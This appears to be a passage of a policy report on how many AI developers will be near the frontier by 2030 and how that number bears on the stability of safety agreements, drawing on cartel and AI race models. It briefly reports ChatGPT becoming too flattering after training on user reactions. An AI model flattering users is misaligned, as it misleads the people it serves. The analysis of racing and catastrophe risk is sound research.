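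The estimate most relevant to followers is also one of the highest. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) looks only at the models that reached each level of capability with the least compute, and finds that the compute needed to reach a given level fell 16-fold to 60-fold a year between 2023 and 2025. Some of those models may have learned from stronger ones or done better on benchmarks than in real work, which would make catching up appear to take less compute than it does.

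### What catching up costs after six and twelve months

The table shows the cost of matching a frontier model that costs $1.5 billion to train today, Matsuoka's estimate for 2026. The figures are illustrative calculations, not taken from a published source. They combine the fall in required compute with cheaper chips. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) finds that a dollar buys 1.49 times as much chip performance each year.

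| Yearly fall in compute needed | Cost after 6 months | Cost after 12 months |
|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | $870 million | $500 million |
| 10-fold | $390 million | $100 million |
| 50-fold | $170 million | $20 million |

In the middle case, a developer that waits six months saves about three-quarters of the cost, and one that waits a year saves 93%. The leading developers will have moved on by then. Frontier training compute grows by a factor g each year, and the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor a, so a follower that stays L years behind needs a fraction

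(g × a)^(−L)

of the compute the leading developers are using at the time. Epoch AI puts g at 5. With a at 10, a follower needs a seventh of the leaders' compute to stay six months behind and a fiftieth to stay twelve months behind.

Two companies' accounts allow a rough check on the figure of $30 million, a fiftieth of $1.5 billion. MiniMax spent about $32 million on final training runs in a year and Z.ai about $26 million, going by the research budgets and proportions they disclosed. In September 2026, MiniMax's best model was about thirteen months behind the frontier and Z.ai's about nine. The close match is partly luck, because the accounts cover an earlier period than the models. It still suggests that tenfold is more accurate for followers than twofold, since the twofold figure would put the cost at $150 million. The two companies' total research compute cost four to eight times as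 much as their final runs.

Small developers may benefit less from better methods than these averages imply. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compares a modern model design with an older one at several sizes. The modern design was 6.3 times as efficient as the older one with 10¹⁵ operations of training compute, and 26 times as efficient with thirty times more compute. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) considers an extreme case in which better algorithms help only developers with enough compute to exploit them. In that case, a follower whose compute stopped growing would stop improving.

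DeepSeek's V4 Pro far surpasses the original GPT-4 despite using less than half as much training compute, which is evidence against the extreme case. The milder version could still be true, and would matter more to university laboratories than to companies that spend hundreds of millions of dollars on research.

Following the leaders will also become more expensive in absolute terms. Matsuoka expects a frontier run to cost $18–38 billion in 2030, with training compute growing 2.5-fold a year. A developer twelve months behind would then need a twenty-fifth of the leaders' compute, or $0.7–1.5 billion per run. If final runs still took 12–23% of research compute, all of its research compute would cost about $3–13 billion a year. The $7 billion DeepSeek raised in its latest round would cover that for between six months and a little over two years.

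### Whether followers can earn a living

A follower must also sell what it builds. In Sutton's model with three equal leading firms, the price is 1.5 times the unit cost. A follower with the same unit cost can therefore sell at a profit only if customers value its model more than two-thirds as much as the leaders' models.

Suppose, as in the central estimate for leading developers, that ten times the spending makes a model worth twice as much. At the rates of progress used above, a model six months behind is worth 56% as much as the leaders' models, and a model twelve months behind is worth 31% as much. If better methods yield a threefold gain each year, as Hao and Merrill assume, the figures are 67% and 44%. A follower competing for the same customers would therefore need a lower cost per answer than the leaders. If its model were worth only 31% as much, that cost would have to be less than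 half of theirs.

That is technically easy when the cost of running a given capability falls 13-fold a year. But the leading developers can sell cheap models too. *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly* (Tabarrok, 2026) argues that open models therefore threaten the leading developers less than they seem to. OpenAI made both models in the science-test example, so it made its own older capabilities cheaper without any follower's help.

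Prices also fall fastest when a capability is new. Roodman and Bye report a fall of 66% a quarter at first, slowing to 32% two years later, and suggest that developers can briefly charge a premium before competition removes it. At the initial rate, the price has dropped by 88% when a follower arrives six months late. Customers may buy far more at the lower price, but the follower still misses the most profitable months.

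Followers with wealthy parent companies or government support are therefore the most likely to last. The number of fast followers will depend on how many such backers exist and on the size of the market.

### Distillation, open weights and departing staff

Imitation is cheap partly because leading developers struggle to keep what they learn to themselves. Azoulay, Krieger and Nagaraj note in *Old Moats for New Models* that patents do little to protect AI models. Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind modern language models, in a freely available paper, and much AI research is too abstract to patent. Secrecy works better because a company can hide its model's weights and training data, and because much of its staff's skill comes from trial and error that no paper records.

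Distillation gets around some of that secrecy, because the follower needs only the stronger model's answers. In an early demonstration that Epoch AI describes, a model called DistilBERT kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities with 3% of the training compute. Both models were tiny by today's standards, so the saving may not carry over to frontier models. The 3% also excludes the compute used to train the teacher.

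Releasing a model's weights lets others start from a finished model. Azoulay and colleagues study the leak of Meta's Llama in March 2023, a week after Meta began accepting requests for access. Within a month, researchers had produced several improved versions. By the end of the year, 30% of new language models from start-ups and academic groups were built on Llama or on models derived directly from it.

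The leak did much less to create near-frontier developers. The descendants the paper lists came mainly from universities and small companies, none of which is in the twelve-month group today. Open weights mainly increase the number of people who can use and adapt a capable model. Epoch AI found that the best open models that run on a consumer graphics card were at most about a year behind the frontier. Even if an agreement covered every near-frontier developer, anyone who had downloaded one of these models could still use it.

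Azoulay and colleagues thought openness might depend on one "rogue" technology giant, probably Meta, and doubted Meta would stay committed. Chinese developers have since become important suppliers of open models. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describes the Chinese industry as heavily open-weight. The supply of open models now depends less on one company, though a handful of businesses could still end it by changing their plans.

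Staff who change employers spread the knowledge that papers omit. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic, for example. But Korinek and Vipra point out that newcomers must pay a premium to hire people from the leading developers, because researchers prefer employers with plenty of compute and talented colleagues. When staff move from a start-up to a larger company, the market can lose a competitor. In March 2024, Microsoft hired the founders and most of the staff of the start-up Inflection and paid $650 million in a licensing deal. Amazon made a similar deal with Adept, and Google made one with Character.AI. Korinek and Vipra think the start-ups had realised that rising costs were reducing the number of developers the market could support.

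### User data, scarce assets and lock-in

Korinek and Vipra worry that AI could repeat the history of online platforms, where many firms entered and lost money for years until only one or two survived. One reason is economies of scale, and another is user data. If a popular model improves by learning from its users, its lead could keep growing.

Goldstein and Salib think user data has lost most of its importance. Developers now improve models largely through reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems with checkable answers and training strengthens whatever produced the right answers. This depends more on well-designed problems and simulated workplaces than on customers. Too much training on users' reactions can even make a model worse, as OpenAI found in 2025 when ChatGPT became too flattering.

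Since 2023, ChatGPT has had by far the largest audience, yet Anthropic had the best model in September 2026, and several companies with far fewer users than ChatGPT were within six months of it. But reinforcement learning has not made development cheap. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions of dollars on data, including practice environments for their models. Companies now have to pay for an advantage that once came free with users, which strengthens the case for treating AI as a market with endogenous sunk costs.

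Azoulay and colleagues put more weight on complementary assets, the things a firm needs besides an invention to profit from it. They list computing infrastructure, the ability to serve models to customers, safety procedures, benchmarks, private training data and user feedback. They expected established companies to control these so tightly that newcomers would mostly build applications on other firms' models.

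Newcomers near the frontier have done better than predicted. Four of the ten developers in the September count were founded in 2023 or later, and they were able to buy or rent most of what they lacked. The prediction is more accurate for the leading developers. The paper also allowed for an oligopoly with a varied fringe of smaller firms, which is close to what has emerged. It warns that strict safety requirements could entrench established firms, much as European privacy law increased concentration among web services.

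Lock-in could make these assets more valuable. In *Up the Stack*, Narayanan and Kapur describe today's models as nearly interchangeable and very easy to switch between. They expect the leading developers to respond by selling products that are harder to leave, such as an AI "digital worker" that accumulates knowledge of how a company operates. A follower with an equally good model would struggle to win business from a company that already used one. Anthropic launched an early version, Claude Tag, in June 2026.

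Lock-in would shrink the market open to followers, and independent ones would have the most to lose. But it would also protect each leading developer from rivals that outspend it, because a better model would draw away fewer customers. In Sutton's model, a market can support more firms when they gain less by outspending each other. Lock-in could therefore make the leading group more stable while shrinking the fringe of followers.

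### AI that speeds up its owner's research

A developer with a better AI model can use it to build the next one faster. Few other industries have this feedback loop, and it is the most serious challenge to cheap imitation. Korinek and Vipra warn that if the gain is large and rivals cannot copy it, the leader could pull steadily further ahead and become a monopolist.

Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, report that in November 2026 the research organisation METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress at about twice its historical rate, with anything from 1.3 to 3 times plausible. METR attributed perhaps 80% of the acceleration to AI, and Lifland and colleagues calculate that AI alone was speeding up progress about 1.7-fold. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, adds that METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent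 further acceleration, though Anthropic had removed parts of the public report.

Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" its own threshold for dramatic acceleration, which is roughly AI doubling the pace of progress. Cotra (2026) thinks Anthropic has already met it, in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment.

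These figures describe overall progress, which rises much less than individual researchers' productivity because experiments still need chips and time, however fast the code is written. Anthropic staff surveyed in April 2026 reported an average fourfold productivity gain, whereas a METR study cited by the AI Futures Project found a gain of only 1.04-fold to 1.2-fold, though its result was probably biased downwards. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* guesses that research staff would have to work five times as fast to double overall progress. Anthropic thought that doubling would require a productivity gain about ten times what it had observed.

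A simple calculation shows how quickly a private acceleration would shrink the near-frontier group. Suppose the leading developers improved by 28 points a year on the Epoch Capabilities Index, twice the usual rate, while Moonshot continued at 14. Moonshot was 5.2 points behind in September 2026. It would fall more than twelve months behind after about eight months if the gap in points is converted to time at the usual rate, or after about twenty months if the lag is counted from the date the leader passed Moonshot's score. Both estimates assume that none of the acceleration reaches Moonshot.

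Leads have not been self-reinforcing so far. Globaia, a website that charts Epoch AI's data, counts 12 times since GPT-4's release that the record passed from one developer to another. Epoch AI's list of record-setting models shows that OpenAI's early reasoning models kept the company ahead for six and a half months from September 2024. Google then took the record and held it for 16 days. By September 2026, Anthropic's research had been accelerating for most of a year, yet it led OpenAI by less than one point.

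One explanation is that all the leading developers have similar tools. Followers can also use some of these tools once the leaders release them. The loop would threaten competition much more if one developer kept a far better research model to itself. Lifland and colleagues expect AI to outperform the best human researchers in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. If that forecast is right, the record since 2023 may be a poor guide to 2030.

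Compute would then matter even more. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* considers an extreme case in which a large improvement in algorithms produces little until a developer has enough chips to exploit it. That would slow the leading developers, but it would also prevent a small follower from using the same algorithms if they leaked.

### Withheld models and scarce chips

Leading developers could protect their advantage by not releasing their best models. Followers would be unable to distil those models and would have to use weaker ones as research assistants. A private lead of six months could have halved the September count.

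But withholding a model is expensive. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* (2026) puts Anthropic's computing bill at almost $10 billion for the three months to September 2026, growing fourfold a year. The company needs customers to pay for that. Since a typical frontier model loses half its share of revenue within twelve weeks, a developer that holds one back for three months may miss the period when it would have earned the most. Long delays make business sense only if a model is worth more for research than as a product, which becomes more likely as AI takes over more research.

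A shortage of chips holds back followers more reliably. American export controls restrict what Chinese companies can buy, and Epoch AI reports that demand still exceeds supply everywhere. It estimates that Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2. Smuggling makes up part of the shortfall. Stewart cites trade data suggesting that $3 billion worth of chips reached China through Malaysia, less than a third of what Anthropic spent on compute in one quarter.

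Even 7% is substantial for a follower, equivalent to about 105,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, each of which can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second. If the site achieved 40% of its theoretical speed, it could repeat the training of DeepSeek's V4 Pro in about three days. Running experiments and serving customers would take far more of its time. Export controls therefore look better able to keep Chinese companies out of the leading group than to push them out of the near-frontier group. That fits the record since 2023, in which Chinese models have neither overtaken American ones nor fallen far behind.

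### What failing imitation would look like

The clearest sign that cheap imitation is failing would be followers' new models lagging further behind at release. Kimi K3 was 4.4 months behind when it came out. If every new model from the main Chinese developers over a year were more than nine months behind at release, cheap imitation would probably be failing.

The gap in scores may already have widened. The best model scored 162.5 on 1 September 2026, and Globaia later put the record at 174. Kimi K3's September score of 157.3 would be 14 months behind that record at the usual pace, and so outside the near-frontier group. But on 4 November Epoch AI changed how it calculates the index, so scores from before and after are not strictly comparable. The next models from Moonshot, DeepSeek and Alibaba will be better evidence than the gap between releases.

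Followers might also stop releasing models, either because they have given up or because they are keeping their work private. Their spending would help show which, since a developer that still buys chips and hires researchers has probably not given up. If followers kept releasing models but had to spend a tenth of the leading developers' budgets to stay a year behind, instead of about a fiftieth, imitation would still work but fewer companies could afford it.

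### Two ranges for 2030

These ranges are judgements based on the calculations above, not the output of a single formula.

| Group in 2030 | Reasonable range | If imitation fails |
|---|---|---|
| Leading developers | 2–5 | 2–4 |
| All developers within six months of the frontier | 3–8 | 2–5 |
| All developers within twelve months | 6–12 | 3–6 |
| All developers within eighteen months | 8–15 | 4–8 |

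Three or four remains the most likely number of leading developers. The lower end of the range is now two instead of three, because AI-accelerated research could let one or two companies pull away. The evidence on imitation doesn't raise the upper end, because low-cost imitation brings a developer near the frontier but doesn't cover the cost of the next advance.

There will most likely be eight to ten near-frontier developers in total. ByteDance, Tencent or Mistral could join the group, and investors may fund new companies. But research costing several billion dollars a year would be too expensive for some of the independent developers in the group today, and mergers or a fall in investment could remove others. This range applies if imitation keeps working roughly as it has since 2023. If it stopped working, most followers would drop out within about two years, leaving the leading developers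 and perhaps one or two companies with wealthy parent companies or government support.

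## How the number of developers affects safety agreements

By 2030 there will most likely be three or four leading developers within a near-frontier group of eight to ten. An agreement among them to limit, test or slow AI development would hold only if each did better by keeping it than by breaking it. Cartels have the same problem. Every member profits when all keep prices high, but any one member can profit more by cutting its price alone. Economists have worked out how the number of members affects this temptation, and part of their analysis applies to AI.

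### The threshold from cartel theory

Kaplow and Shapiro (2007), in *Antitrust*, describe a market in which n equal firms sell the same product in one period after another. Firms that keep to the agreed price divide the industry's profit, π, equally. A firm that charges slightly less wins every customer and earns all of π, but only for one period. The others then cut their prices to cost, and nobody makes a profit again. Let δ be the value today of a dollar of profit next period. Keeping the agreement is worth

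π/n × (1 + δ + δ² + …) = π/(n(1 − δ)),

and breaking it is worth π. Firms can therefore sustain cooperation if

δ ≥ 1 − 1/n.

The threshold is 0.50 for two firms, 0.67 for three, 0.75 for four and 0.88 for eight. It rises because each firm's share of the cooperative profit shrinks as more firms join, while the reward for cheating stays the same. Going from two firms to four raises the threshold by twice as much as going from four to eight.

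Taken literally, this condition is very easy to meet. If firms notice a price cut within a month and the interest rate is 1% a month, the discount factor δ is about 0.99, and a hundred firms could keep a cartel going. Kaplow and Shapiro comment that the theory "proves too much", because real rivals often compete.

The threat of a permanent price war is hard to believe because the firms fighting it would all prefer to make peace. If the price war would instead last K periods, at most about K firms can sustain cooperation. By the same reasoning, if AI developers would notice a defection within a month and race for a year before restoring their agreement, the agreement could hold among up to about twelve members.

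The threshold also assumes that an agreement already exists. A cartel needs consensus on the terms, a way to detect cheating, a credible way to punish it, participation by enough of the industry, and barriers that keep new firms out. According to Kaplow and Shapiro, having more firms makes the first four harder to achieve.

### A race that may be won only once

Some of this carries over to safety. Near-frontier developers deal with one another repeatedly, and each would gain from a safer industry but be tempted to let the others make the sacrifices. However, cheating is much harder to specify. Cartel members can agree on a numerical price, whereas developers would have to agree on which experiments, training methods or tests to allow. Cartels have similar trouble restricting product design, because members struggle to define which improvements are allowed.

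The assumption that a defector takes the whole market at once is too pessimistic for AI, because customers take weeks to switch and a developer short of chips cannot serve all of them. If a firm can increase its sales by at most a fraction g before the others respond, the threshold for δ becomes g/(1 + g). A firm that can only double its sales needs a δ of at least 0.5, whether it has two rivals or nine.

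The most important difference is that a race to build very capable AI might end with a permanent winner, whereas a price war can always resume next month. Kaplow and Shapiro analyse a milder version of this problem, in which a disruptive innovation may end the cartel. If that happens with probability ψ each period, the firms behave as if their discount factor were δ(1 − ψ) instead of δ. In AI, breaking the agreement could itself cause the disruption.

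A small change to the cartel model, made here as an illustration, shows how much this matters. Suppose that a developer that defects has a chance w of gaining a permanent lead and taking all future profits. Otherwise the others punish it as before. It keeps the agreement if

1/n ≥ (1 − δ) + δw.

For very patient developers, with δ close to 1, the condition becomes w ≤ 1/n. An agreement between two developers fails if a developer that defects once has more than a 50% chance of winning the race. The limit is 33% for three developers, 25% for four and 10% for ten. Patience no longer solves the problem, because a patient developer also highly values a permanent win.

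Fear of a catastrophe, by contrast, makes agreements easier to sustain. If a sprint for the lead has a chance q of causing a disaster that ruins everyone, the condition for an agreement to hold becomes w(1 − q) ≤ 1/n. With q at 50%, an agreement among three developers could hold with w as high as 67%.

Nobody knows the value of w. A few months' lead has not been decisive so far, but it could be worth far more if AI takes over most AI research.

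### Racing to the precipice

While the cartel threshold concerns whether an agreement holds, race models describe how dangerous the situation is without one. The best known is from *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), in which n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability drawn at random between zero and μ, and chooses a safety level, s, between zero and one. The team with the highest score, which is capability minus safety level, wins. The winner's AI is safe with probability s and causes a disaster otherwise.

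A team gets a payoff of 1 from its own success, 0 from a disaster and 1 − e from another team's success, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 a team doesn't care who succeeds, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. A high μ means that skill matters more than cutting corners.

The easiest case to solve is the one in which no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. Suppose a team lowers its safety level by a small amount, ε. Its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning is worth se more than letting a rival win. The cost is the extra risk of disaster in the races it would have won anyway, which is ε/n. The gain equals the cost when

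s = μ/(en),

or s = 1 if that expression is larger than one. Adding teams lowers s because each team is less likely to win, and so bears less of the risk that it creates.

The table shows the probability of a disaster, calculated from the paper's formulas for one example with μ = 2 and e = 1.

| Teams | No team knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Every team knows all of them |
|---|---|---|---|
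| 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 3 | 33% | 50% | 53% |
| 5 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 10 | 80% | 82% | 82% |

In this example, the race is more dangerous when teams know how they compare with their rivals. That knowledge gives a weak team a reason to take risks and a leader with a close rival a reason to lower its safety level.

Adding teams can sometimes reduce the danger. When each team knows only its own capability, only weak teams take large risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against many rivals. With μ = 5 and e = 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 3% to 1.3%. This happens only when capability matters much more than caution in winning the race. Armstrong and colleagues conclude that merging teams usually helps and that dividing them would help only in very specific situations.

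The model has one round, so a team cannot slow down in return for a rival's restraint. It also assumes that only the winner can cause a disaster. Later models relax both assumptions.

### Newer race models

In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) model firms racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that performs a wide range of cognitive tasks at or above human level. Each firm divides scarce resources between speed and safety. When the same total resources are split among more firms, the firms devote a larger share to speed and a disaster becomes more likely. Beyond a critical market size, firms keep racing even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value for them. Dziuda explained to UChicago Harris (2026) that a catastrophe would affect a firm whether or not it had taken part, so the firm may as well try to win.

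The same critical size determines whether extra resources make AGI safer. Giving each firm more resources can make AGI safer when there are few firms, because each can spend more on safety as well as speed, but it increases the danger when there are many. Restricting chips could therefore have opposite effects in a market of three developers and a market of ten.

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, quantifies a similar race. The model covers the period between AI that automates machine-learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each laboratory decides how much of its compute to use to make its AI more capable. Reaching the more advanced AI earlier improves a laboratory's odds of winning a commercial prize, but a catastrophe at any laboratory ruins all the laboratories.

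| Laboratories | Compute spent on capability research | Length of the period | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, racing | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| 3, racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| 4 or 5, racing | 95% | 15 months | 81% |
| 3, under a common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

The 75% starting risk is an assumption taken from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, so the risk levels mean little on their own, and comparing the reductions is more informative. Removing one of three laboratories lowers the risk by 22 percentage points, while a rule that binds all three lowers it by 69. If Gan starts from a 25% risk instead, the common rule lowers it by 21 points.

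The number of laboratories matters in this model for two reasons. Each laboratory counts only its own share of the danger it adds, and each extra rival is one more from which it could take the prize. In the main version, Gan assumes that adding laboratories does not add danger if they all keep the same pace. In another version, each laboratory adds a fixed amount of danger of its own. Individual laboratories may then slow down as their number grows, but the total risk still rises in every case calculated, up to five laboratories.

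Both papers predict dangerous races among self-interested firms. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) reaches a more hopeful conclusion, at least for two firms that can observe each other and change speed at any time. In its model, safety knowledge advances at a steady rate, and disaster becomes possible when the leading firm's capability gets ahead of it. If the risk is low, both firms race. If it is high, the leader holds back in its own interest. At intermediate risk, either racing or restraint can be an equilibrium, and the outcome depends on what each firm expects the other to do. An agreement would be most useful in this last case, because it could change those expectations without having to change either firm's interests.

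Fear of catastrophe doesn't always produce restraint. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models a catastrophe that harms every player, so the loss cancels out when a player compares going first with letting a rival go first. The same would be true with more than two players. This result depends on the danger being the same whoever goes first, whereas in Fudenberg and Koh's model a leader that pauses makes everyone safer. The models therefore differ on whether one developer's restraint lowers the risk or only changes who causes the catastrophe. Restraint is more likely to change only who causes it when ten developers are close together than when two are.

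### Experiments on group size

Laboratory experiments have tested whether people behave as these theories predict. *Two Are Few and Four Are Many* (Huck, Normann and Oechssler, 2004) reports the best-known experiment on group size. Participants acted as firms in markets of two to five and repeatedly chose how much to produce. The group earned most if everyone produced little, but each member could earn more by producing more.

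The temptation to break an agreement grows with the number of firms, for example in a standard market where the price is 100 minus total output and each unit costs 1 to make. Firms that cooperate fully produce 49.5 units in total. If each firm maximizes its own profit instead, as in Cournot competition, the total is 66 with two firms, about 74 with three, about 79 with four and 82.5 with five. A firm that breaks a full agreement for one round, while the others keep to it, raises its own profit for that round by 12.5% if there are two firms and by 56% if there are four.

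Huck and colleagues found some collusion among pairs. Groups of three produced about as much as Cournot competition predicts. Groups of four and five never colluded and usually produced the Cournot amount or more.

Other experiments have generally had similar results. *Market Concentration and Incentives to Collude in Cournot Oligopoly Experiments* lists several that found more collusion in smaller groups, including one in which collusion increased as the number of firms fell from six to four and from four to two. The difference between two and three firms is less reliable. One of the listed studies found more frequent collusion in groups of two than in groups of three, but the effect was not statistically significant among participants who were managers.

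More practice does not seem to help larger groups collude. An earlier experiment suggested that people slowly learn to collude if they play for 1,200 rounds. Oechssler, Roomets and Roth repeated it and confirmed the result for pairs, but none of their four-firm markets became permanently collusive, and average output in those markets stayed above the Cournot level.

These results suggest that tacit restraint would be fragile among three or four leading developers and very unlikely among ten. They are less informative about a negotiated agreement, because participants in most of these comparisons could not talk to one another, and communication can make a large difference. Kaplow and Shapiro describe the Sugar Institute, through which American refiners met every week from 1927 to 1936 to set and interpret rules that limited price-cutting. Some members cheated, but the others kept the arrangement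 going by limiting their retaliation. AI developers could hold similar meetings about safety, within the limits of antitrust law.

Collusion experiments also do not include a race. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), pairs of people repeatedly chose between safe and unsafe development. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each further round. Participants took more risks when they fell behind. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) extends a game of this type to more than two companies, with language models as the players. An unsafe move brings 1.5 steps of progress, while a safe move brings one step and has a cost.

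If real developers behave like the participants in the first of these experiments, those with the weakest models are the most likely to break an agreement. A larger group will usually include more such developers.

### Agreements that only some developers join

In one respect, environmental treaties resemble safety agreements more than cartels do, because outsiders benefit from the members' restraint. No higher authority can force a country to join a treaty or stay in it, so Barrett (1994), in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*, asked which treaties would survive if every country followed its own interests. He found that these treaties achieve little when many countries share the resource.

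VoxEU's *Global environmental problems need regional solutions* lists three conditions that a stable agreement must meet: it is profitable for its members, no member wants to leave, and no outsider wants to join. To see how these conditions limit membership, suppose there are ten developers. Each developer that exercises restraint loses 2.5 units and gives all ten, including itself, a benefit of 1 unit.

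Two developers would not form an agreement, because each would give up 2.5 to gain 2. Three would, because each would come out 0.5 ahead. None of the three would leave, because the other two would then abandon the agreement and the one that left would lose its 0.5. A fourth developer would gain only 1.5 by joining, compared with 3 by staying out and benefiting from the others' restraint. The agreement therefore stops at three members, even though all ten developers would gain 7.5 each if everyone joined.

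In this example, the number of members is the cost of restraint divided by the benefit, rounded up. If the cost were 1.5, only two developers would join. If it were 9.5, all ten would join, but each would gain only 0.5. In *A Theory of International Co-operation*, Barrett (1998) similarly concludes that only a "small" number of countries can sustain full cooperation, though the limit depends on the problem and can be below three or at least 200.

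Treaties often try to avoid this problem with a clause that they take effect only once a minimum number of parties has joined. *Endogenous minimum participation in international environmental treaties*, by Carraro, Marchiori and Oreffice, shows why self-interested countries would accept such a clause. If the minimum in the example were ten, each developer would know that refusing meant losing the whole 7.5, so all ten would join. But the threat to abandon the agreement may not be credible, because if one developer refused, the other nine would still gain 6.5 each by going ahead without it.

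The threat to abandon the agreement is more believable when partial restraint achieves little. The example assumes that each developer's restraint adds to the total benefit, as is roughly true for pollution. But if any single developer could cause a catastrophe, nine restrained developers and one reckless one might be hardly safer than ten reckless ones. The nine would then have reason to abandon the agreement if the tenth refused to join, which would give the tenth a stronger reason to join. If it still refused, the other nine could lose most of the benefit.

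### How long outsiders take to catch up

Outsiders also limit how long members can afford to wait. Suppose the nearest follower outside an agreement is six months behind and keeps its pace. If the leaders stop, the follower catches up in six months. If they halve their pace, it gains half a month every month and catches up in twelve. In general, if the gap is G months of normal progress and the leaders continue at a fraction p of their normal pace, the follower needs

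G/(1 − p)

months. Leaders that slow down by only a quarter have two years.

The table applies this to the September 2026 lags, measured by the usual pace of progress. The calculation is illustrative and assumes that outsiders' pace does not change.

| Developers in the agreement | Nearest outsider | Months to catch up if members stop | If members halve their pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic and OpenAI | Moonshot | 4.4 | 9 |
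| All six American developers | Moonshot | 4.4 | 9 |
| The six, plus Moonshot, Alibaba and DeepSeek | Z.ai | 9.0 | 18 |
| All ten | MiniMax | 12.6 | 25 |

The time an agreement gains depends on how far behind the best outsider is. Expanding the agreement from two members to six adds no time, because Moonshot is still outside. Even an agreement that covered every near-frontier developer could stop progress for only about a year before others caught up. That estimate would be shorter if ByteDance or Tencent were closer to the frontier than MiniMax.

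Followers would probably not keep their pace, however, because they rely on the leaders' research and models. If a share d of a follower's progress depends on continuing progress by the leaders, the time it needs to catch up becomes

G/((1 − d)(1 − p)).

When d is one half, a follower six months behind would take 12 months to catch up if the leaders stopped and 24 months if they halved their pace. There appears to be no published estimate of d.

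The slowdown would also come late, once a follower neared the frontier, had nobody left to copy, and had to pay for its own experiments. Until then, a follower six months behind could keep learning from models the leaders had already released, so it might close most of the gap at nearly its old speed. But a follower used to working with a fraction of the leaders' compute would be poorly prepared to overtake them. Dependence on the leaders may therefore do more to stop followers from overtaking than from catching up.

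A pause could help outsiders in other ways. Members that trained fewer models might rent their spare chips to outsiders, and researchers who wanted to work on the most capable systems might leave to join them. Investors and customers could follow. If an agreement did not account for these effects, d would be smaller than it first appears.

Developers outside an agreement may also change their plans in response to its members' restraint. In Gan's model with three laboratories, if one almost stops capability research, the other two cut theirs from 50% of compute to 35%. The risk falls from 75% to 57%, only 27% of the reduction the same rule would achieve if it bound all three.

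When one laboratory holds back slightly, whether its rivals also slow down depends on how many there are. Gan finds that they do so only if the prize for winning is more than n(n − 2) times the value of the business that a laboratory keeps even if it loses, where n is the number of laboratories. If the prize is smaller, they speed up. With two laboratories any prize is enough, but the prize must be more than three times the value of that business with three laboratories, eight times with four, and 80 times with ten. Setting an example is therefore a much better strategy in a small group.

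The leaders' restraint can still succeed if a follower catches up. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's equilibria, a leader pauses while the follower races to catch up, and both pause once they are level, provided that they are not too far ahead of safety knowledge. The months before the follower catches up could then give researchers time to make the next models safer, but this depends on the follower also wanting to stop.

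### Unequal size, trust and rivalry between states

A few unequal developers can be harder to keep in an agreement than a larger number of equal ones. In the cartel model, the smallest firm has the most to gain by cheating, so the threshold for δ becomes one minus its market share. The hypothetical market with shares of 40, 30, 20 and 10% needs a δ of 0.90, the same as ten equal firms. This assumes that the smallest firm could capture the whole market. If it lacked the chips to grow quickly, it would threaten a commercial agreement less, but it could still build a dangerous model.

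Hostility between developers can matter as much as their number. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, when no team knows anyone's capability, the danger depends only on the number of teams multiplied by their enmity, so ten teams with an enmity of 0.2 are exactly as dangerous as two with an enmity of 1. Developers that would be content to see a rival succeed safely could therefore be much more cautious than their number suggests. Trust also matters, because a developer that expects others to cheat may race even if it wishes them no harm.

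If the American and Chinese governments made a safety agreement on behalf of their companies, it would have two parties instead of ten, and the cartel threshold would fall from 0.90 to 0.50. But governments may care more than companies do about beating their rivals, which would make the agreement harder to keep.

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models two states in which the winner of a safe race gets 1 and the loser gets 1 − W, where W is the winner's advantage. The paper sets the safety level of a race at 0.85. Suppose for illustration that this means an 85% chance of avoiding disaster, and that a state which races alone is certain to win. Two equally matched states that both pause can each expect 1 − W/2, so a state gains by breaking the pause only if W is above 0.30. With three equally matched players, the threshold would be 0.23, and with ten it would be 0.17. A pause is therefore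 easier to keep with fewer players if W is the same, but two states that regard losing as a disaster would find a pause harder to keep than ten companies that expect to share the market.

How quickly others can detect a defection may matter more than all of these factors. Suppose developers discount profits by 1% a month and see a 5% chance each month that a breakthrough will end the agreement anyway. Next month's cooperation is then worth about 94% of this month's, and longer delays in detection reduce that value further.

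| Time before others notice a defection | Value of δ | Most equal developers that can sustain cooperation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 0.94 | 16 |
| 3 months | 0.83 | 5 |
| 6 months | 0.69 | 3 |
| 12 months | 0.48 | None |

An agreement among ten developers could hold if each noticed cheating within a month, while an agreement between two would fail if cheating stayed hidden for a year. The exact numbers depend on the assumed 5%, but Fudenberg and Koh's model has the same trade-off. In their model, restraint is harder to sustain if firms can hide new capabilities until they deploy them.

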